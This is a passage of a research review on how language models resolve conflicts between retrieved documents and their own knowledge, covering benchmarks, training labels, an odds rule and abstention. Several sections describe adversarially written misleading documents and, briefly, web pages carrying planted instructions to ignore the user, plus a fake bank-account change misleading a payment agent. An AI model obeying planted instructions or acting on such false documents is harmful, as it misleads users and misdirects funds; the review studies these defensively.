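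Training can also make a model follow a stated request more reliably. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) paired each question and passage with two instructions, one to use only the context and one to ignore it, and changed the target answer to match. They counted a model as correct only if it answered correctly under both instructions. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 did so for 85% to 95% of test pairs. The Llama model did slightly worse on questions that required an extra step of reasoning and much worse on arithmetic problems in which the context changed the value of a number.

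### Do models adapt to what the user asks for?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on models without special training in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* They defined three user needs, each with its own instruction. The Context-Exclusive instruction is to use only the supplied text and to answer "I don't know" if none of it is relevant. The Context-First instruction is to use relevant text where there is any and memory otherwise. The Memory-First instruction is to answer from memory when certain and to use the text otherwise.

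The instructions for Context-Exclusive and Context-First require the model to use relevant text "even if the knowledge is INCORRECT". Wu and colleagues say a user might want this for compliance work, creative writing or hypothetical scenarios. The next table applies their scheme to the Pink Floyd question, for a model that is certain of the true answer.

| Instruction | Original passage | Altered passage | Irrelevant passage |
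|---|---|---|---|
| Context-Exclusive | Pink Floyd | The Rolling Stones | I don't know |
| Context-First | Pink Floyd | The Rolling Stones | Pink Floyd |
| Memory-First | Pink Floyd | Pink Floyd | Pink Floyd |

They tested Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. They took questions from HotpotQA and DisentQA, two existing datasets to which other researchers had added conflicting passages, and from URAQ, a new one. For URAQ, a language model wrote simple statements, made a false version of each, and wrote questions that take several steps to answer. Each input contained between one and 1,000 passages, at most one of them relevant.

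Under the strictest measure, a model passed a question only if it gave the right answer for all nine combinations of instruction and passage. No model passed more than half of the questions on any dataset, and the smaller Llama model sometimes passed almost none. The larger Qwen model did best overall, though its score on URAQ was up to 44.4% lower than on the other datasets. Models could score this low even if they usually followed the instructions, because a model with 92% accuracy on each combination would pass only about 47% of the questions if its errors were independent.

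Wu and colleagues note that most retrieval systems pursue one objective, usually to put the retrieved text first. They didn't train a model for a single need, so they didn't directly measure how much such training hurts performance. Under their scheme, the correct answer for the altered passage is "The Rolling Stones" under Context-Exclusive and Context-First, but "Pink Floyd" under Memory-First. This implies that a model trained so heavily on either label that it ignored the instruction would fail every question on the strictest measure, however well it did on the other passages.

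Telling models not to use their memory, as the Context-Exclusive instruction does, had mixed effects. With conflicting passages from HotpotQA, the Qwen models gained almost 20 points compared with the other two instructions, but the Llama models lost up to 10.2. With correct passages, the smaller Qwen model lost up to 12.1 points. The instruction made models too cautious about passages that contained the answer. Wu and colleagues sampled questions that models answered wrongly only under Context-Exclusive despite a correct passage, and between 52% and 98% of those wrong answers were "I don't know", depending on the model and dataset.

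GPT-5.2, a more recent OpenAI model, also has trouble with such instructions. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave it multiple-choice questions with passages that agreed or disagreed with its memory. When told to use only its own knowledge, it chose its original answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible conflicting one and 33.7% with a plausible conflicting one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible conflicting passage than with an agreeing one. The overall pattern stayed the same when they changed how strongly the instructions were worded.

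The plausible passages came from datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer, so GPT-5.2 wasn't necessarily accepting a falsehood when it changed its answer. But it did fail to follow the instruction. Stating the request makes the right answer clear to labellers, but a model may still give the other one.

### Accepting a false supposition

In a supposition, the user asks the model to accept one false statement and otherwise keep using what it knows. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses the example of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but remember that the tower is in Paris. If the user instead supposes that New York is in Canada, the tower is still in France.

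Yamin and colleagues first tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with yes-or-no questions about causes. When the supposition contradicted the models' prior knowledge, accuracy fell to around 50%, the same as guessing. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples helped only slightly. But some of the intended answers are debatable. In one question, the model must assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then say whether excessive rain makes cacti grow.

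To find out what goes wrong in training, they trained small models from scratch on invented facts and taught the models to combine two facts to answer a question. They then fine-tuned the models on questions with suppositions. A third of the suppositions changed the first of the two facts, a third changed the second, and a third were irrelevant.

The models quickly learned to repeat the name in the supposition. This shortcut works when the supposition changes the second fact, as with Paris and Italy, because the new name is then the answer. It fails when the supposition is irrelevant, as with New York and Canada. The models never did well on irrelevant suppositions, even though these were as common in training as the other kinds.

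Fine-tuning on a new task doesn't always cause this problem. The same models learned to write out their intermediate steps with perfect accuracy in a task without suppositions. Yamin and colleagues suggest that learning to override stored facts may make models worse at retrieving them. That would fit the poor results on irrelevant suppositions, where a model has to retrieve both facts from memory.

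The difficulty largely disappeared when Yamin and colleagues mixed the suppositions into the models' original training. In one version they marked these examples with a special token, an extra symbol in the input, and in another they left them unmarked. Accuracy approached 100% in both versions, even on the kind of supposition that a model handled worst, but it rose faster with the token.

They didn't test the token in fine-tuning, where the problem had appeared. Also, every unmarked example still contained a supposition, which distinguished it from an ordinary question. A token could make much more difference when the input is only a question and a passage, and the label is sometimes "The Rolling Stones" and sometimes "Pink Floyd".

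Follow labels may encourage the same shortcut. The target for a single-fact question is the substituted name, which the model can copy from the passage. The passage covers every fact in the chain even for ConFiQA's chained questions. A model can score well on these questions without combining a false statement with its own knowledge, so a high score doesn't show that it could answer the novelist's question about the lead singer.

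### False assertion or accurate report?

If a model reads the altered biography and answers "The Rolling Stones", it isn't obvious whether the answer is a false claim or an accurate report of what the passage says.

The answer is arguably a false assertion because the user asked about the band and the model made a plain statement about it. A user who hasn't seen the passage will end up with a false belief. We would call a person dishonest if they knew the right answer and gave the wrong one without saying it came from a document. Bi and colleagues' training targets are especially open to this objection. The target for the question about Bobby Moore states the false facts without mentioning the passage and ends "So the final answer is Željko Komšić".

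The answer could count as a report, because people often leave out "according to the text" when everyone understands it. Someone who says that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street isn't making a false claim about a real person. Minder and colleagues describe a user who gives a model an opinion article and asks for its main argument, then for criticisms of that argument. The user wouldn't take the summary as the model's own opinion. In the same way, the answer "The Rolling Stones" could be short for "The Rolling Stones, according to this passage".

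Whether an answer works as a report of the passage or a claim about the world depends on whether the user knows where it came from. A user who pasted in the biography will probably take the answer as a report, while one whose assistant retrieved the biography without showing it will probably take the answer as a claim about the world. The model may receive the same input in both cases, so a follow label can train it to give an honest report to one user and mislead the other.

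Wording can remove much of this ambiguity. "According to the document, they were in The Rolling Stones" is true whoever reads it. Li and colleagues' method partly does this by training the model to add "from context" to its answer, but the tag helps only if the user sees and understands it. If the software removes the tag before showing the answer, the user sees only a false statement.

An answer that names its source can still mislead the user. "According to the leaflet, you can take eight tablets a day" may be an accurate report, but a patient is likely to act on it. If the model has good reason to believe that the limit is now six, the answer should say so. It could give both figures, which requires a different kind of label.

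Resist labels can also lead to false statements. If the copy editor asks which band the document names and the model answers "Pink Floyd", the answer misreports the document, even though Waters and Gilmour were in Pink Floyd. A court interpreter who silently corrected a witness's mistake would misreport the testimony in the same way.

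## What each label assumes about the source

A patient who asks how many tablets they can take wants the truth, so whether a model should answer from the leaflet it retrieved or from memory depends on which is more likely to be right. Let p be the probability that memory is right and r the probability that the passage is right, which is the reliability of its source. Assume for now that memory and the passage are wrong independently of each other, and that their errors are spread evenly over n possible wrong answers.

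Suppose memory gives one answer and the passage gives another. If the passage is right, memory has made a mistake and landed on one particular wrong answer out of n, which has a probability of r(1 − p)/n. If memory is right, the passage has done the same, with a probability of p(1 − r)/n. Dividing one by the other cancels n and gives the odds for the passage against memory:

odds = r(1 − p) / (p(1 − r))

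The odds exceed 1 only when r is greater than p. A user who wants the truth should therefore get the passage's answer only if the source is more reliable than the model's memory. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, the odds are 0.07/0.27, or about 0.26, so the model should answer from memory. With r = 0.95, they are 0.095/0.045, or about 2.1, so it should give the passage's answer. The table shows what this means for 1,000 questions.

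| With p = 0.9 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 855 |
| Only the passage right | 70 | 95 |
| Only memory right | 270 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 5 |

The rule is useful mainly when p or r varies between questions, because otherwise it amounts to always using the better source. Suppose memory is right 99% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half, while the passages are right 80% of the time on both halves. Using memory alone gives 74.5% accuracy, and using the passages alone gives 80%. Using memory for the first half and the passages for the second gives 89.5%.

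### When the mistakes are related

Models learn from the web and then retrieve from it, so memory and passage often contain the same mistakes. Let b be the probability that both are right. The passage alone is right with probability r − b and memory alone with probability p − b, so the odds in favor of the passage, averaged over all disagreements, are (r − b)/(p − b). The passage is still more likely to be right only if r exceeds p, but the odds can be much more lopsided than when errors are independent. Suppose again that p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, but the passage is also wrong whenever memory is. Then b is 0.7, and the passage never corrects memory. If both contain the same mistake, they agree, so the model can't detect the mistake from a conflict between them.

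Shared mistakes matter even more with several passages. On a yes-or-no question, three independent sources that are each 70% reliable outweigh a contradicting memory that is 90% reliable, with odds of about 1.4 to 1 that the sources are right. If all three copied the same page, they count as one source, and the odds are 0.26 to 1.

Some wrong answers are also more likely than others. When a model's memory of who runs Amazon is out of date, it will nearly always name Jeff Bezos. A passage with a randomly substituted name will rarely name Andy Jassy, Bezos's actual successor. This difference multiplies the odds by α/β, where α is the share of memory's mistakes that produce the answer it gave and β is the same share for the passage. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.01 (invented figures), even the 70% source is more likely to be right, with odds of about 13. A passage naming a likely successor is therefore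 more credible than one naming Richard Fairbank. But if somebody is spreading one particular false name, β is close to 1 and this advantage disappears.

The rule picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right, but both can be wrong. With p = 0.3, r = 0.4 and many possible wrong answers, the rule favours the passage, but the passage is right in only about 32% of conflicts and neither answer is right in about 48%.

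### The reliability implied by the training data

As with the Bobby Moore passage, a model fine-tuned on conflicts it can't tell apart learns odds of a/(1 − a) for the passage's answer, where *a* is the share of those conflicts in which that answer is the target. Setting these odds equal to the odds in the rule gives how reliable the source must be for this training to suit a user who wants the truth. The table leaves out cases where both answers are wrong.

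| Share of conflicts with the passage's answer as target | Implied r if p = 0.9 | Implied r if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Training only on follow labels assumes that every source is infallible, and training on data in which memory wins every conflict assumes that every source is worthless. A resist label on an altered passage is correct for that example, since the passage is false. But the model learns how often passages are wrong from the whole dataset, so labels that are individually correct can still teach it the wrong rate.

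For this reason, recipes with resist labels usually mix in true passages, which made up half the passages in Knowledgeable-R1's training data. But the model then learns how often passages are true in the mixture, a rate the developer chose for training. Suppose the model's memory is 90% reliable. When it conflicts with a hospital's drug reference that is 99% reliable, the reference is right 11 times as often as memory, but when it conflicts with a forum that is 60% reliable, memory is right six times as often as the forum. A model trained on an even mixture will treat both sources alike unless something in the text distinguishes them.

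The right mixture also changes as models improve. A source with r = 0.95 is more likely to be right than a memory with p = 0.9, but against a memory with p = 0.97, the odds in favor of the source fall to about 0.6 to 1. Data that suited an earlier model could therefore make a more accurate one rely too heavily on retrieved passages.

### How far models trust a wrong passage

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how six models handled such conflicts. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answer by different amounts. For doses, records and news figures, they multiplied the number by factors from 0.1 to 10. For names, they made slight, significant and comical changes, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

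| Model | Chose the passage when only memory was right | Chose the passage when only the passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus accepted correct passages as often as GPT-4o did but wrong ones only half as often, so a model can reject more false passages without rejecting more correct ones. The standard prompt told models to use the retrieved text, which partly explains why they followed it so often. GPT-4 followed the passage less when a looser prompt told it to use reasonable judgment.

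The models' behaviour resembled the rule in two ways. They accepted a wrong passage less often the further it was from their own answer, and less often the more confident they were in that answer. Wu, Wu and Zou measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer when it had no document. A rise of 10 percentage points in this probability lowered the rate of choosing the passage by 4.5 points in the set of questions with the strongest link, and by about 1 point in the set with the weakest.

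When a model's memory is wrong, how far a passage differs from that memory is a poor guide to whether the passage is true. In one question about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, the correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted a document altered to say 45 mg, and when it rejected one altered to say 300 mg, it went back to its wrong answer of 20 mg.

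### Health questions and newer models

Later models still follow wrong documents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, on 49 questions about whether a treatment works. Twenty-two were about COVID-19 and 27 about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already judged web documents for each question as helpful or harmful. The study added documents that language models had written to mislead. Some reversed the facts in a helpful document, and others argued for the wrong answer from scratch.

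The table shows how often the models' answers agreed with the medical evidence when the user asked a neutral question and each model got a single document.

| Document | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, from the web | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
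| Helpful, with facts reversed | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| Written from scratch to mislead | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

On general health questions, a helpful document raised GPT-5's score by about 17 points and a harmful one lowered it by 38. By these figures, giving GPT-5 a document helps on average only if fewer than about 31% of documents are harmful, or about 18% if the harmful ones are written from scratch. These thresholds are rough because the scores without a document come from so few questions.

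GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate from memory on both kinds of question, but it resisted harmful documents much better on the COVID-19 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest this is because developers trained models more heavily against pandemic misinformation. If so, a model's reliance on a document depends on more than the accuracy of its memory. However, the documents came from different collections, and the COVID-19 ones may have been less persuasive.

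GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time when given a misleading document written from scratch and a question worded to favour the right answer. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39% or 45%, depending on the order of the two documents. But when a ranking program chose the ten best-matching passages from the whole collection, over 90% of them had been written by language models to mislead, and GPT-4.1 got only 13% of the neutral general-health questions right. An attacker can write ten pages almost as easily as one, so a model shouldn't count them as ten independent sources.

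Amirshahi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the documents themselves in most of their tests, so the results don't show how often a search would return harmful ones. They used a language model to judge whether each answer agreed with the evidence. A second model mostly gave the same verdicts, but both could miss subtle errors.

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* includes more recent models. Its benchmark, Epi-Scale, has 2,250 questions, each with an original passage and an altered one. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash altered the passages and was also the main model tested. The researchers tried ordinary retrieval, an instruction to override the passage when it conflicts with established facts, and a five-step prompt called Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD). In CDD, the model states the passage's answer, states its own, compares them, examines the claim that causes the conflict and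 then decides.

| Method, with altered passages | Swapped name | Contradiction | Shifted date | Distracting text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Instruction to override | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| CDD | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

The model did better with ordinary retrieval of altered passages than with no passages, so the alterations can't have removed all the useful evidence. The researchers acknowledge this and treat Epi-Scale as a controlled stress test. They also gave Gemini 500 questions, and the only passage for each was the most common misconception about it. Ordinary retrieval scored 15.0% on these questions and CDD scored 62.0%. They call this a worst case, and they didn't test the model on those questions without a passage.

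CDD scored 67.2% with the original passages, compared with 84.9% for ordinary retrieval. It loses about 18 points when the passage is sound and gains 15 when someone has altered it, so it improves the overall score only if more than about 54% of passages are altered. The researchers report that the two methods tie on the harmonic mean of the two scores, but that measure gives sound and altered passages equal weight, and few operators would keep a document collection in which half the passages were wrong.

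The newest models in the study were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested between January and March 2026 along with the smaller Haiku 4.5. With ordinary retrieval, they scored between 76% and 79% on the altered passages, and CDD added between 2 and 5 points. They may have done better than Gemini because Gemini wrote the alterations, which could mislead other models less. The researchers ran each test once and didn't check whether the small gains from CDD were statistically significant.

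### Training on the model's own confidence

A model could apply the rule itself if it knew p and r. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the resulting behaviour *situated faithfulness*. The model weighs its confidence in its own knowledge against its confidence in the passage, and gives the right answer whether or not the passage is right. They score this behaviour by averaging the model's accuracy with right passages and its accuracy with wrong ones, which gives the accuracy a user would see if r were 0.5.

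A model that copies every passage would score about 50% on this measure. With ordinary prompts, Llama-3-8B scored 51.0%, GPT-4o mini 51.7% and GPT-4o 53.9%. GPT-4o mini did better without any passages, at 59.0%. Warning GPT-4o that the passage could be wrong and letting it judge for itself raised its score by up to 24 points.

One of their simpler methods needs no training. The model answers once from memory and once from the passage, and software keeps the memory answer if the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. Under the rule, the threshold should equal r. The researchers set it to 0.5 or tuned it on sample questions. A threshold tuned where half the passages are wrong will be too low for a good source, so the system will keep too many answers from memory. The method worked better than the reverse, which applies the threshold to confidence in the passage. On Llama-3-8B, the two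 scored 58.7% and 50.0%, respectively. A model's confidence seems to be more reliable for its answers from memory than for a passage, which is a reason to estimate r from outside the model.

The trained version, Confidence Reasoning Direct Preference Optimization (CR-DPO), uses pairs of written explanations. When the model's memory is wrong, Huang, Chen and colleagues give it a correct passage and ask it to explain why the passage is right. They then tell it, falsely, that its own answer is right and ask it to explain why. Training makes the first explanation more likely than the second. When the model's memory is right, training favors the explanation that defends it. The labels favor the correct answer, as resist labels do, but the model also learns to write out its reasons for trusting the passage or its memory.

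For example, one altered passage stated that Richard Daley was mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years. Before training, Llama-3-8B recalled the correct dates of Daley's time as mayor of Chicago but still answered "Philadelphia". After training, it used the same dates to reject the passage.

The next table compares ordinary prompting with CR-DPO on Llama-3-8B. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of wrong passages above which CR-DPO is the better choice.

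| Questions | Memory alone | Right passage, ordinary | Right passage, CR-DPO | Wrong passage, ordinary | Wrong passage, CR-DPO | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 9.7% | 71.6% | 4% |
| TriviaQA | 69.7% | 96.0% | 85.3% | 12.0% | 61.0% | 18% |
| PopQA | 43.0% | 98.3% | 89.3% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 42.7% | 87.3% | 76.3% | 12.0% | 36.0% | 31% |
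| FreshQA | 32.7% | 91.3% | 70.0% | 2.7% | 29.3% | 44% |
| ClashEval | 19.3% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 40% |

The break-even point is lowest where memory is best, much as the rule predicts. RedditQA is the most realistic of these sets, because its wrong passages are mistakes people made in Reddit posts, and it also shows the largest benefit. But its questions are multiple-choice, which makes the right answer easier to recognise.

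A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* tested CDD by inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it would trust the passage completely and that no conflict existed. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, though the inserted sentence was partly an instruction and Gemini may simply have obeyed it. The Claude models' accuracy hardly changed, so their gains from CDD may not have come from the reasoning they wrote down.

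### Confident and wrong

The rule goes wrong if the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. On the questions about names in ClashEval, GPT-4o gave its answers an average probability of 84.7% but got only 44.5% right without a document. If a source is 70% reliable, using GPT-4o's confidence as p gives odds of 0.42 for the passage, so the rule favors memory. Using its actual accuracy gives odds of 2.9, which favors the passage. Llama-3 was even more overconfident, with an average probability of 73.2% and an accuracy of 22.8% over all questions. A model can also be underconfident. On Olympic records, GPT-4o was right 62.8% of the time but gave its answers an average probability of only 49.8%.

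As a partial remedy, Wu, Wu and Zou compared GPT-4o's confidence with and without the document and kept the more confident answer, which raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Answers given with a document tend to have higher probabilities, so they next ranked those answers separately from answers given without one and compared the ranks. This raised accuracy to 75.4%, but mistakes from wrongly relying on memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. This adjustment also can't help if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

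Facts that have changed since training are even harder to handle. A model's confidence reflects how consistently its training texts supported an answer, and those texts may all have named Bezos as head of Amazon. A model could be perfectly calibrated when its training data ended and later become overconfident without any change to its weights. Suppose it is 98% confident in "Bezos" and reads a passage naming Jassy from a source that is 95% reliable. The simple rule gives odds of 0.39 in favor of Jassy, so the model rejects the correct passage.

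A better estimate multiplies the model's confidence by the probability that the fact hasn't changed. If such a post has a 10% chance of changing hands each year and the training data are two years old (invented figures), p falls from 0.98 to about 0.79. The odds in favor of the passage rise to about 4.9, so the passage is more likely to be right. A book's author doesn't change, so p needs no such adjustment there. To use this estimate, a model needs today's date, the date its training data ended and information about which kinds of fact change.

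FreshQA, whose questions vary in time sensitivity, gives some evidence of the danger. CR-DPO lowered Llama-3-8B's score with right passages by 21 points on this dataset, more than on any other. Prompting the model to reason in writing about its confidence, without preference training, gave an even lower score of 66.0%, so the preference training wasn't the cause. Some of these errors probably come from confidence in outdated answers, but FreshQA's questions also vary in difficulty, and the published scores don't separate changed facts from stable ones.

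### Believing a claim and obeying an instruction

Developers have published rules about retrieved text, but these mostly cover whether a model should obey instructions in the text, not whether it should believe the text's claims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Search results and other tool output have "No Authority". If a web page contains an instruction to ignore the user, the model should disregard it unless someone with authority has told the model to follow the page's instructions. An earlier version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to treat such instructions "as information rather than instructions to follow".

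A source can be reliable without having any authority over a model. A model doesn't have to follow instructions in a current drug leaflet, but the leaflet may be better evidence about the dose than the model's memory. In the terms of the rule, a search result can have no authority and an r of 0.99. A user's instruction to answer from a document also doesn't make the document true. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the ranking as a way to decide which instructions apply, so the ranking can't determine whether a model should answer "Pink Floyd" or "The Rolling Stones".

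The 2025 version treats the two dangers separately. It lists obeying malicious instructions hidden in a website as pursuing the wrong goal, and giving an incorrect medication dose as a mistake in carrying out the task. For the second kind, it recommends avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an 18 August 2026 update that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which concerns belief rather than obedience.

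Training data should also distinguish commands in documents from factual claims, so that a model learns to use a document's facts without obeying its commands. But a model that ignores commands can still be misled by false claims. For example, an assistant paying an invoice might find a page falsely stating that the supplier has changed its bank account. The page gives no instruction, but if the assistant believes it, the money goes to the wrong account.

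## Labels that ask for the disagreement to be reported

An assistant that finds a new bank account for a supplier can pay into the new account, pay into the old one, or stop and tell its user that the two don't match. A model can likewise be trained to report the disagreement when a passage is false. One example is the question of which band Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in, paired with an altered passage that names The Rolling Stones. The table shows three training targets that avoid choosing between a follow label and a resist label.

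| Target | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Both answers | "From the passage: The Rolling Stones. From memory: Pink Floyd." |
| Abstention | "My sources conflict, so I can't answer." |
| Description of the conflict | "The biography I found names The Rolling Stones, but as far as I know they were in Pink Floyd." |

None of these replies is false, whether the user is asking about the band or the document, but some are more useful than others. A copy editor checking the biography and a friend settling a bet can both find what they need in a reply that names both bands, while the abstention helps neither.

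### One answer from the passage and one from memory

In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained a T5 model with 11 billion parameters to give two answers to every question. They made four kinds of training example from Natural Questions, using entity substitution for the counterfactual ones. For the Pink Floyd question, the targets would be as follows.

| Passage supplied | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
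|---|---|---|
| Original | Pink Floyd | Pink Floyd |
| Counterfactual | The Rolling Stones | Pink Floyd |
| None | Unanswerable | Pink Floyd |
| Random, on another subject | Unanswerable | Pink Floyd |

When the passage is counterfactual, the target contains both a follow label and a resist label. Each label has its own place in the output, so the two don't contradict each other, and a model can in principle reach zero training loss on both.

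On 1,365 test questions with altered passages, the model gave the passage's false answer in the right place 84.9% of the time. A model trained only on original passages, with one answer per question, gave the false answer 66.8% of the time. The first model's two answers should have differed, but they were identical in 18.5% of cases. Leaving the "unanswerable" examples out of training raised the share of identical answers to 92.5%, and leaving out the counterfactual ones raised it to 99.7%, so the model needed both kinds to learn to separate its answers.

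In one success, the altered passage credits the Sistine Chapel ceiling to John Locke, and the model answers "John Locke" from the passage and "Michelangelo" from memory. In one failure, the passage replaces Sigmund Freud with Robert Remak as the founder of psychoanalysis, and the model gives Remak as both answers. The model can also give its answer from memory as both answers, as it did with "Johnny Depp" when a table listed Ben Savage as the star of *Pirates of the Caribbean*.

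The answer "from memory" should be the same whatever the passage says, but its accuracy was 31.1% with no passage, 44.7% with an altered one and 74.9% with the original. Neeman and colleagues suggest that altered passages contain hints. For instance, a passage that says Brazil borders Poland, Slovakia and Belarus makes Ukraine easier to recall.

The 74.9% is more worrying. For at least four in ten questions, the model presented an answer as coming from its own memory although it couldn't give that answer without the passage. A user would think two sources supported the answer when only one did. The training encourages this, because the two targets are always the same when the passage is true, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

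Newer models also have trouble recalling what they know after reading something false. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) gave models false facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, on questions the models could answer unaided. Qwen3.5-35B then answered correctly only 8.2% of the time, although the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. Its accuracy rose to 67.0% when it first wrote notes confirming or contradicting individual facts. Writing such notes raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 12.0% to 32.2%.

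When a model gives both the passage's answer and its own, the user has to choose between them. A copy editor who wants the passage's answer can use that one, but someone settling a bet about a band wants the true answer and can't tell which it is without knowing the band. A patient who reads that a leaflet allows eight tablets but the model's own answer is six at least has a reason to ask a pharmacist. Software that needs a single value, such as an account number for a payment, can't use two answers unless its developer writes a rule for choosing between them.

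Giving two answers also makes every reply longer, which an operator could partly avoid by showing the second only when it differs from the first. In the *DisentQA* tests, the answers differed on 81.5% of altered passages and 6.5% of original ones. If 1% of an operator's passages were false and these rates stayed the same, only about one in nine of the replies showing two answers would involve a false passage.

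### When to decline

A refusal saves the user from a wrong answer but sometimes withholds a right one. Pham and Tran give a right answer a score of 1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0. If the probability that an answer is right is q, answering has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

so the model should answer only when q is above one half. If a wrong answer costs w instead of 1, the threshold becomes w/(1 + w). For a drug dose, where a mistake might cost nine times what a right answer gains, the model should be more than 90% sure.

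In the earlier example, where memory is right 90% of the time and the source 70%, memory is right in about 73% of disagreements. That is accurate enough for a question about a rock band but not for one about a drug dose. A model trained on labels that require a refusal for every conflict would therefore withhold many answers worth giving.

The rule also requires good estimates of q. Pham and Tran built a system that writes down what each source supports, then answers or declines. On their own benchmark, declining when the estimated probability of being right was below one half raised the system's score by 3 to 6 points compared with always answering. On ClashEval, the set of questions with altered documents, the Llama version was overconfident: it gave its answers an average 49% probability of being right, but only 18% were.

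Another method, which ignored the documents and declined 62% of the questions, beat that version on ClashEval because 89% of the documents were altered. But it scored 53.9 points lower than Pham and Tran's system on the unaltered documents.

Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, tested whether models can decline to answer when prompted, without further training. They retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each question. If none contained the reference answer, the correct response was "unanswerable". On Natural Questions, Gemma-7B gave this response in 52.4% of these cases and Llama-2-7B in only 2.8%. But Gemma also answered "unanswerable" to 28.6% of the questions whose passages did contain the answer, compared with 0.7% for Llama.

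About 68% of the questions had a passage containing the answer. Out of 1,000 questions, Gemma would refuse about 168 that it should refuse and 194 that it should answer. It might have answered some of those 194 wrongly, so the number of correct answers lost is probably lower. Llama would refuse only about 14 questions, and it nearly always made something up when the passages had no answer.

Park and Lee also added a passage that contradicted the correct answer and told the models to respond "conflict" if the documents disagreed. The table shows results for Natural Questions.

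| Model | Reported the conflict | Accuracy with no added conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35.9% | 66.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 34.0% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 20.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 6.7% | 57.9% |

With an ordinary prompt, adding the contradicting passage made GPT-4o mini switch to the false answer on 16% of the questions it had got right, and Gemma on 33%. Most of these models missed most conflicts, and missing one often led to a wrong answer.

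Recent models can detect conflicts much better if software breaks the task down. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash one claim and one document at a time and asked whether the document supported or contradicted the claim. By combining these judgments, they identified 90% of the conflicts in their benchmark and falsely flagged about 2% of the other cases. The benchmark includes passages from MacNoise, Hong and colleagues' set of rewritten documents. The two tests are too different to show how much of the improvement comes from the newer model. Checking every claim against every document takes many model calls.

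Even when a model notices a conflict, declining may be the wrong response. In one of Park and Lee's examples of conflicting documents, the question is what a Scotch bonnet is, and the documents describe a chili pepper and a sea snail, both correctly. In another, a document from May 2017 puts OPEC's membership at 14 and one from June 2018 puts it at 15. Someone who wants the latest figure should get 15, which the model can work out from the dates.

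### Different responses to different conflicts

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that the right response depends on why the documents disagree. They collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each. For each question, two annotators independently classified the disagreement and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

| Type of conflict | Example | Desired response | Questions |
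|---|---|---|---|
| None | When did the *Titanic* set sail? | A direct answer without hedging | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Summarise each view neutrally | 115 |
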